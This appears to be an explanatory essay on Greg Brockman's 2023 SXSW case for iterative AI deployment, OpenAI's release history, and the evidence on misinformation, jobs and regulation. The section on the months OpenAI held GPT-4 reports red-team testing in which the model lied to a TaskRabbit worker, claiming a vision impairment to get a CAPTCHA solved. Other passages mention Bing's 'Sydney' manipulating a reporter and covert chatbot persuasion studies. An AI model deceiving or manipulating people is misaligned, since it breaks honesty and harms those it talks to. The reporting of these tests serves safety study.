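# Greg Brockman's defence of iterative deployment at SXSW 2023

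## What was the interview, and what had OpenAI released by then?

On 10 March 2023 the journalist Laurie Segall interviewed Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, on stage at South by Southwest (SXSW), a yearly festival of technology and the arts in Austin, Texas. Brockman defended iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing successively more capable AI systems to the public and using what it learns from each to make the next safer. He argued that a company building powerful AI should release its systems early and in steps, so that failures appear while they are still small and the company can learn from them before the stakes rise.

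Brockman left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe in 2015 to help found OpenAI. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, a little over three months before the festival. The Daily Dot (2023) reported that people who could not get a seat queued nearly halfway round the fourth floor of the Austin Convention Center. SXSW listed the interview as *OpenAI Co-founder on ChatGPT, DALL·E, and the Impact of Generative AI* (2023) (DALL·E is OpenAI's image generator). The blurb, which SXSW leaves to participants to write, listed "ethical guardrails" as a topic.

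GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, came out four days after the interview. The panel's date comes from a photo caption in Axios' *AI dominates South by Southwest* (2023). The programmer Willison (2023) copied out OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement on 14 March, and Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, covered the release a day later. Lorek, a local reporter, gives 13 March instead and writes that GPT-4 appeared during the conference. The festival was still running then, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Brockman was on stage to defend GPT-4.

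OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4 when Segall asked Brockman how powerful the next system was. He declined to discuss unreleased work, but said that OpenAI releases a system only once it feels good about the system's safety, which makes the company's own confidence the test. Brockman knew much more than the audience about the next system. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, as he recalled in September 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

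### The record of what Brockman said

SXSW filmed the session and put the video on demand the next day. The other sources are press reports and a repost of machine-generated captions for the whole conversation. The captions are the fullest text, but transcription software and reporters both make mistakes, and in two places the quotations in the press differ from the captions in ways that change the meaning.

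One concerns political bias. Business Insider's *At SXSW, OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman tried to quell misinformation fears* (2023) quotes Brockman as wanting a system that will "treat all mainstream sites equally", and so discusses bias against certain sources of information. The captions have "sides", not "sites". Brockman used almost the same sentence, with "sides", in a separate interview during the festival, printed in Axios' *Checking in with Open AI* (2023), so he was talking about politics rather than news outlets.

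The other discrepancy is in the fullest press report, *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (Yao, 2023), in which OpenAI does extra work to make ChatGPT more "alive". The captions have "aligned", the field's word for making a system do what people intend, which fits the context much better. Yao also quotes Brockman on a coming internet whose content "is alive", which may explain the slip.

The versions agree elsewhere. SXSW's recap quotes one line that matches the captions, "Every organization, government or otherwise, is going to have to understand AI", and Lorek's longest quotation also matches them. It is safer to paraphrase most of the rest.

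### How a language model learns

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Brockman described two steps in making a language model.

In step one, the model learns to predict the next word. The training software shows it real text with the next word hidden, and the model gives a probability for each possible word. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it would have given the true word a slightly higher probability. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true word. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one in two and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous quantity of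 text. GPT-2, a 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages.

According to Yao's report, Brockman explained how text prediction could produce more than a good autocomplete by telling a story about Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who was working on language while the company's leaders pursued what they considered more serious projects. A model trained on Amazon reviews turned out to contain a very good detector of whether a sentence was positive or negative. Brockman thought this showed that prediction had moved beyond syntax to meaning, and OpenAI decided to take the work further.

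A model fresh from step one has read true and false statements alike and will continue either. Step two teaches it which answers people prefer. OpenAI (2022), in the post that launched ChatGPT, gave the procedure in more detail than Brockman did on stage:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Trainers ranked several alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies as a person would.
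3. OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its replies earned higher scores, and went through the process several times.

This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it seems to change how a model behaves much more than what it knows. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions of GPT-4 before and after human feedback did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. This matters for Brockman's case for release because the public takes part in step two. Ryan Lowe, who co-led alignment work at OpenAI, told Kahn that OpenAI had refined GPT-4 partly with what it learned from people using ChatGPT. So a public release can give a company a lot of information about how its model misbehaves, and a way to act on it. It presumably does less to change what the model can do.

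### From open source to a paid interface

OpenAI's founders wanted to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, would benefit all of humanity. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that they had imagined a point when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Their first idea about safety was openness. According to Yao, they thought free access to the research would let anyone build good AI, which would offset the bad actors. Brockman said at SXSW that they originally planned to open-source everything, publishing code and trained models for anyone to download, run and alter.

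That ended with GPT-2 in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model that could write coherent prose for a page or more, and the company declined to release it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters by its later count, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. By May it was calling its approach staged release, which meant publishing one system in parts or to widening groups of users. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Synced (2019) dates the release of the full model to 5 November.

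Outside researchers tested GPT-2 in the intervals between releases. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers had judged the model's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. When the full model came out, OpenAI reported that its text had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a survey by Cornell University researchers, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

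Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues wrote up the exercise for OpenAI in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). According to MIT Technology Review, they concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That last finding is weak evidence that staged release worked. The nine quiet months could also mean that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, and OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable. It also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The delay did not give OpenAI much control over the technology either, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Once the last stage made the full model available for download, OpenAI had no way to take it back.

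OpenAI fixed that particular problem with its next release, GPT-3, by keeping the model on its own computers. In June 2020 it offered access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) called the API the company's first commercial product, though it began as a free two-month private beta (*OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, The Next Web, 2020).

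Brockman is listed as one of the announcement's three authors, so it is a fair guide to what he thought nearly three years before SXSW. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for research. Few organisations could have run such large models anyway. And an API "feels inherently safer", because OpenAI could begin with a few users, widen access over time, and cut off anyone who did harm. Before a customer's application went live, OpenAI's staff asked how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it.

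The third reason is the one that makes iterative deployment workable. A company that hosts its own model can watch what people do with it, change it and switch it off, none of which it can do with a copy on somebody else's machine. The API, which OpenAI considered safer, also brought in money, and OpenAI listed money as its first reason. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but the choice of an API is poor evidence of which motive was stronger.

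### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In a section of the launch post headed "Iterative deployment", the company wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, a model for writing computer code, had shaped the new system's safeguards. So the approach Brockman defended in Austin was already written company policy.

Brockman told Segall that OpenAI had launched the chatbot carefully. Staff and outside testers had tried it for months, and OpenAI had deliberately made it over-cautious. The company wanted to avoid having to switch it off within three days. Brockman was thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released and soon withdrew after it began producing racist messages. OpenAI had never built a consumer app before, and "definitely we were nervous", he said.

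Some of this work was red teaming, which means paying experts or testers to try to make a system misbehave before it is released. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that training a model to be more cautious also makes it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. It added that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense or followed harmful instructions. The company asked users to report bad outputs and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback.

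Brockman's later account has a different emphasis. He told Stratechery in 2026 that OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use the chatbot, which did not suggest a coming hit. He already thought GPT-4 would be the model that changed the world, and saw ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, as a way to get the serving infrastructure "battle-tested" first. The 2026 version makes the launch sound more like a rehearsal than a designed safety experiment, though the two accounts are compatible, since a company can test a chatbot for months and also want practice at running one.

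OpenAI does not seem to have expected many people to use ChatGPT. A news report that Willison (2023) excerpted describes a betting pool among employees on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman announced that it had reached a million users within five days. According to the same report, the launch was so low-key that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. This is awkward for a policy of small steps, because OpenAI had thought about how the model might misbehave but underestimated the number of users by a factor of at least ten.

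By the time Segall interviewed Brockman, OpenAI had released four or five further versions of ChatGPT. He said that factual accuracy had improved and that old jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its rules, had stopped working. OpenAI had also cut the price of its technology by about 70% in 2022 and roughly tenfold in early 2023. Brockman told Axios that the company wanted the technology to be as widely available as possible, partly because "we need feedback".

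## Why did Brockman think early release was safer?

At SXSW, Brockman defended early release partly as a way to get feedback and partly because he worried about what he called the overhang, the gap between what AI can already do and what the public expects and is prepared for. If a company improves its models in private for years, public expectations don't keep up, and schools, employers and governments have to cope with the whole difference on release day. Releasing each model along the way means people only have to cope with the latest improvement.

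A few weeks earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI had similarly argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

### From the overhang to early release

Brockman also argued that real users find failures that testers miss. He gave an example at TED a month later, in April 2023. When OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to Khan Academy, an education charity, people there noticed that the model didn't check students' arithmetic. If a student thought that one plus one made three, GPT-4 would continue from that answer. Sal Khan, the charity's founder, spent 20 hours giving the model feedback, and OpenAI fixed the problem over a couple of months. Brockman also said at TED that OpenAI had feared people would use GPT-3 mostly to spread misinformation and tip elections, but the most common misuse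 was Viagra spam. *跟TED演讲学英文*, a Chinese study guide, prints the whole TED session in English.

Both stories suggest that a developer learns things from outsiders that it wouldn't have guessed, but they are weaker evidence for releasing a model to everybody. Khan Academy was a partner with early access, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that even limited internal use had exposed failures the company's tests missed. So somebody has to use the model for real work, but it's unclear how many people that takes.

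Brockman also wanted failures to surface before AI systems became more persuasive or more subtle. The example discussed on stage was "Sydney", the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged a reporter to leave his wife. Murray (2023) quotes a line from the chatbot that February: "You're married, but you love me." The failure was obvious. A more capable chatbot with the same fault might have been persuasive enough to do damage, or might have influenced the reporter so gradually that he never noticed.

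Brockman also had a rule of thumb: if a company releases a system and nothing fails, it probably waited too long. Software founders have a similar maxim, that a first version that doesn't embarrass anybody was launched too late. Brockman himself said that the rule doesn't hold in every case. A release that seems to go smoothly may have subtle failures that nobody has spotted yet, in which case an even earlier release would have been a mistake. The rule also only makes sense when failures are minor and the company can undo them, so few people would want to apply it to the first system that could help someone make a pathogen.

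He closed by describing progress as a "slow roll", which is probably how it looks to OpenAI staff, who see every intermediate model. Someone who first noticed AI when ChatGPT came out and tried GPT-4 less than four months later saw two large jumps. This difference in perspective is more or less what Brockman meant by the overhang.

Brockman's well-known contrast between early release and building in secret comes from his TED session and does not appear in the captions of the SXSW session. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had asked him why OpenAI's conduct was responsible and not reckless. According to the TED transcript, Brockman described a default plan in which "you build in secret, you get this super powerful thing", then work out how to make it safe, press go and hope. "I don't know how to execute that plan," he said. He found it terrifying, and saw releasing imperfect systems as the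 only other path. But there are many plans in between, such as testing for longer, widening access more slowly, or training the next model later.

Brockman also used the word "overhang" at TED, but there he meant advances that nobody has yet put together. Chips and algorithms improve whether or not anyone trains a large model, so a longer wait means a bigger leap when somebody does. A company can reduce this kind of overhang only by building more powerful systems sooner, whereas it can narrow the gap in public understanding, which Brockman described at SXSW, by showing people what it already has. A person could therefore agree with everything he said about the overhang at SXSW and still think that OpenAI should slow down.

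### When do small steps help?

The argument depends on harm growing more than proportionally with the size of the jump that people are unprepared for. As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI capability is going to rise by 4 units, and the harm from each release is the square of that jump. Four releases of size 1 cause 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 units of harm, while one release of size 4 causes 4 × 4 = 16. If harm is only proportional to the jump, both routes cause 4 units, and smaller steps are no safer.

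So Brockman's argument depends on big surprises being disproportionately worse than small ones, which seems plausible in many cases. For example, a school that could rewrite one exam over a summer couldn't rewrite all of them in a week.

The sum also assumes that people finish adapting to one release before the next arrives. If they don't, the remaining gap carries over, and each release adds 1 to it. In the table, the harm from each release is still the square of the gap at that moment.

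| Release plan | Share of the gap people close before the next release | Gap at each release | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps of 1 | All | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Four steps of 1 | Half | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 9.8 |
| Four steps of 1 | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 30 |
| One jump of 4 | – | 4 | 16 |

On these numbers, the four steps do less harm than the single jump only if people close a bit more than a quarter of the gap each time. If they don't adapt at all, early release is worse than waiting, because the public suffers from the small gaps as well as the big one. The exact figures are arbitrary, but the benefit of gradual release does depend on people adapting, so a company can't get it just by releasing often.

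Early release may not protect against irreversible failures. Suppose capability level 4 is the first at which a system can do something catastrophic. The releases at levels 1, 2 and 3 may go well and raise everyone's confidence without giving any warning of this, so the release at level 4 is still the first real test.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, raised this problem with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*. According to Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, the draft said that deploying weaker systems would help "avoid" a situation in which humanity has one shot to get it right. Soares replied that he didn't think this would help with the one-shot problems he expected. He also thought the sharp changes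 he predicted had little to do with whether OpenAI deployed continuously. The published version says "minimize" instead of "avoid".

That is a small edit, but "minimize" is easier to defend. OpenAI can't use weaker systems to prepare for a failure that only stronger ones have. Still, Soares said he was noting his disagreement, not arguing for it, so his comments give someone who expects smooth progress little reason to change their mind. His other suggestion, that developers can also learn about a model by studying how it works inside without releasing it, holds whether or not progress is smooth.

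### Racing

The table treats the speed of AI progress as fixed, but releases might increase it. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argued that even a harmless chatbot does damage, because it attracts money and rivals and so leaves researchers less time to learn how to control dangerous systems. He pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site, where the estimate for superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. That would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

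Alexander also noticed that OpenAI's argument, read literally, supports a much slower release schedule than the one OpenAI followed. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and it was preparing to release GPT-4 when hardly anyone had adapted to the earlier systems.

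He then tried to work out what better argument OpenAI might have in mind, and came up with three candidates:

- **Keeping a lead.** Careful companies should stay ahead now and slow down later, when there are dangerous models to study and the extra time is worth more.
- **Using up the easy gains.** If researchers find the efficient algorithms now, later progress will depend on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. This is close to what Brockman said at TED.
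- **An early fire alarm.** If the first really frightening failure comes sooner, the world may have longer to respond before a catastrophic one.

Alexander was sceptical of all three. OpenAI's lead in language models had lasted only months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic caught up. Alignment researchers told him they already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. And the plan relies on companies becoming careful just when they have the most to gain from being careless.

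Sydney was a sort of test of the fire-alarm idea. Alexander thought everyone had laughed it off. But in late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that the signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" and wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree. The labs did not pause, so the public failures of early 2023 were followed by a lot of alarm but not much action.

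The signatories asked labs to stop training models, not to stop releasing them. Whether a training pause would help depends on which of Brockman's two meanings of "overhang" describes the problem. A pause is attractive if the public hasn't caught up with the technology, because it gives people six months to do so. But if the problem is progress that no one has yet put together, a pause makes things worse because chips keep improving in the meantime.

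OpenAI had itself looked into the risk of a race. The GPT-4 system card, the safety report published with the model, gave the risk of accelerating AI development as one reason for spending eight months on safety work before launch. Forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce the acceleration, and so would quieter publicity. OpenAI had this forecast and still launched in March. The launch may still have been right, since another six months would also have left the public further behind. Quieter publicity might not have achieved much, given how low-key the ChatGPT launch had been.

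OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms. It gave no threshold for such a shift. Soares told Altman that the passage was too vague for him to quite understand.

At TED, Anderson told Brockman that rivals were saying OpenAI had forced them to release products without proper guardrails "or we die". Brockman replied that the whole industry was moving. He said he would rather the powerful technology arrived in 500 years than in five, to give people time to get it right. But he didn't think anyone had that choice, because the chips and algorithms would keep improving.

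This is a decent answer if other companies would have released similar products at about the same time anyway. But Anderson's remark that Google and Meta were "scrambling to catch up" suggests that ChatGPT changed what they did, which would make the answer a poor one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly supports iterative deployment for current models, later called ChatGPT, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a "starting gun" for spending on AI. He added that this effect has little to do with whether progress is smooth. Of the objections to Brockman's argument, racing seems the hardest to answer, because it applies even if he was right about everything else.

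### Does progress come in small steps?

Lessons from one model can help make the next one safe only if the two are fairly similar. Brockman's main evidence at TED for this similarity was that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, though he said it was still early days. He also mentioned that the model could add two 40-digit numbers but, oddly, often failed to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one. Smooth average scores can hide jumps in particular skills, and safety often depends on those skills.

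Brockman claimed that even nuclear weapons developed more smoothly than people think, if one looks at capability. Large bombing raids had already destroyed whole cities, so in one sense the atomic bomb continued a trend. But the example is awkward, because one aircraft could now do what had taken hundreds, and defences built for the earlier raids were not much use against it.

OpenAI made smooth progress an explicit assumption two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, when systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. It argued that anyone who expects this should treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as practice for AGI, and gave this as its reason for withholding GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.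 In that continuous world, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of its safety history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of the caution came from thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly.

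The documents from 2019 support Brundage's position. OpenAI said then that it was worried about misuse, and a person can worry about misuse without having any view on how AGI will arrive.

Brundage cared more about the burden of proof. He read the 2025 statement as saying that concerns are alarmist without "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that otherwise companies should "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Brockman's rule of thumb has a somewhat similar tendency, because if a trouble-free release is evidence of waiting too long, each success becomes a reason to test less next time. Mowshowitz thought hindsight had distorted the GPT-2 story in the same way. OpenAI didn't know in 2019 that the model would turn out to be harmless, and released it in steps to find out. He thought iterative deployment could be great, but only if a company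 uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had a more practical doubt. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. This seems right, and it means a company has to consider how different each new model is instead of deciding once for all of them.

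In the same 2025 statement, OpenAI allows that some future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. It might then test the model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools that the model had developed. Brockman also accepted on stage that early release isn't always the safer choice, but neither he nor OpenAI gave a test for telling when it stops being safer.

### The months OpenAI held GPT-4

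OpenAI had a large overhang of its own when Brockman spoke. GPT-4 had been finished since the previous summer but was still unreleased, a wait he later described to Stratechery as a "six-month delay". In the first week after training, he had felt that AGI was becoming real. Meanwhile, the public was getting used to an older model that OpenAI's staff could hardly imagine anyone wanting.

OpenAI's private work on GPT-4 at first looks like the secret plan that Brockman called terrifying, which was to build something powerful, work on its safety in private, then release it. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. ARC found it ineffective at this. But in one test, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.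 When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Testers found this fairly subtle and persuasive failure before the public had access to the model. ARC did not get to test the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in ways relevant to the test.

On balance, the delay looks consistent with Brockman's argument. He never claimed that a company should release a model the day it finishes training, and GPT-4 still had many acknowledged flaws when it came out, so by his own rule OpenAI hadn't waited too long. The order of releases also fits his argument, because OpenAI released the weaker model first and used some of what it learned to refine the stronger one, although Brockman's later explanation for that order was mostly about testing the servers.

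The delay shows that "early" meant before the model was perfect, and that early release still left room for several months of private testing. GPT-4's safety is therefore partly due to the delay. Brockman's argument also doesn't determine how long the delay should be, because he gave no way to weigh the overhang, which is a reason to shorten it, against the need for testing, which is a reason to lengthen it.

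OpenAI also did not keep GPT-4 entirely to itself before the launch. On launch day, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of the model. Sydney, discussed on stage as an example of a failure that surfaced while it was still harmless, therefore came from the model OpenAI was still holding back.

Brockman told Anderson in 2023 that the best approach "may shift". By 2026 he was telling Stratechery about a "Defender's Window", a period in which people who protect computer systems get access to powerful hacking abilities before attackers do. He still thought that restricting access too tightly wastes time that defenders need. But giving some people access before others is closer to how OpenAI released GPT-2 than to how it released ChatGPT.

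## How did Brockman answer on misinformation, jobs, regulation and profit, and what followed?

Brockman's case for early release depends on society being able to absorb the effects of each release, whatever they are. Segall tested this by asking whether the harm would fall on voters, workers, or regulators who didn't yet understand the technology. She also asked whether a company with investors could be trusted to care about that harm.

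### Misinformation

Segall cited a forecast that 2024 would be the "last human election". Brockman replied that fakery is old and only its cheapness is new. He expected people to value trusted sources more, along with proof of where a text or picture came from. He was somewhat reassured that people had misused GPT-3 for medicine spam rather than propaganda.

The 2024 elections went more or less as Brockman might have hoped, though not quite for the reason he gave. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in a database of AI use in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They estimated that a fake similar to any of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a video editor or a voice actor, so cheap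 fakery wasn't new. They thought the hard part was getting a fake in front of people, and that the people who believe one mostly agree with its message already.

The results look worse in a larger count by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zürich. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) collected 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident, and 69% of the incidents were catalogued as harmful. But the 69% reflects how reports described an incident's role, not how many votes it changed, and IPIE (2025) acknowledged that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure. Both counts also miss incidents that nobody noticed.

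Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the outsized effects people had predicted for 2024 didn't happen. They had expected this, because campaigns are bad at persuading people. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections.

A chatbot can also mislead voters without fakes, by arguing with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least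 the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
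| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and participants could hardly tell the true claims from the false ones. This is a problem for Brockman's hope about trusted sources, because people who can't tell they are being misled have little reason to look for a better source.

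In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

But these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

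Everyone in those experiments had also agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people haven't. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

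This comes close to testing Brockman's worry about a subtler Sydney. The result is reassuring, with some caveats. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so the effect may be small partly because it had few chances to do so. A shift of 1 point could also matter if one company's chatbot pushed a very large number of people in the same direction.

By the 2026 US midterms, campaigns were using AI heavily. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which puts the 2024 total at around $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads. The economics blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that polls still underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence that the ads had little effect,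 since Republicans might have done even worse without them. Tadepalli also mentions better evidence, a campaign that had chatbots text voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them, so even an AI that can beat a champion debater is limited by how few people answer.

Brockman's expectation about proof of origin has proved less accurate. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them. Voters may well want such notices, though.

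### Jobs

On jobs, Brockman said the real story was "amplification of what humans can do". He said that no whole job had yet been automated, and that the most important skills would be judgement and knowing when to dig into the details. He named content moderator, someone who checks posts against a platform's rules, as the job most at risk.

AI can amplify workers and still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose it lets each member of a team of ten do 25% more work. Eight people can now do what ten did, and if the company has no use for the extra output, it can let two go or not replace them when they leave. The team then has fewer jobs, even though AI hasn't automated anyone's whole job. The effect on employment therefore depends heavily on whether demand for the work grows when the work gets cheaper, which Brockman's answer didn't address.

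There is good evidence that AI can amplify people's work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

Brockman's example of content moderators has held up fairly well. Five months after SXSW, OpenAI published a method for moderating content with GPT-4. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TikTok was laying off hundreds of staff in Malaysia as it shifted towards AI moderation, and in August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British jobs at risk, many of them in moderation. TikTok said that automation already removed over 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. But it also planned to move some of the British work to other European offices, so some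 of those jobs would have gone to other people. Unions pointed out that staff were about to vote on union recognition.

It is harder to tell whether AI has reduced employment more widely, because higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could have reduced recruitment in the same years.

Two studies try to isolate the effect of AI, and they disagree:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used US payroll records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, which rules out some of the interest-rate explanation, though not a general fall in demand for, say, junior programmers. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks and not where it helps people do them.
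- Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found essentially no effect on pay or hours through 2024, even among workers who used chatbots a lot.

Both studies can be right, since an employer can stop hiring beginners without changing anything for existing staff. If they are, Brockman was right about people who already had jobs but too optimistic about people looking for their first one. But neither study was an experiment, so other causes are possible. The Danish data also end before AI agents could do long tasks unsupervised.

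### Regulation

Segall asked whether AI should go through a process like drug approval, in which a company must show a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. Brockman preferred to regulate harms instead of means. On this view the law should forbid fraud, for example, whether or not the fraudster used a language model. He also expected every government agency to need its own AI expertise, since AI would be used in all their fields.

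This approach suits visible harms that can be fixed afterwards, like the medicine spam, but works poorly for rare and irreversible ones. A regulator who waits for those to happen acts too late, which is largely why drug approval exists.

OpenAI's position on regulation varied. Two months after SXSW, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. This was much closer to Segall's suggestion than to Brockman's answer. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be a disaster.

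The European Union's AI Act partly follows Brockman's principle. It sets some rules according to use, fairly closely matching his approach, with stricter ones for areas such as hiring and credit. But it also has rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) that apply however the models are used. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is a clear case of regulating means, and its advantage is that a regulator can apply it before anything has gone wrong.

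The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to approve a model before release, so developers can still release first, as Brockman wanted, but they risk more if the model turns out to be dangerous.

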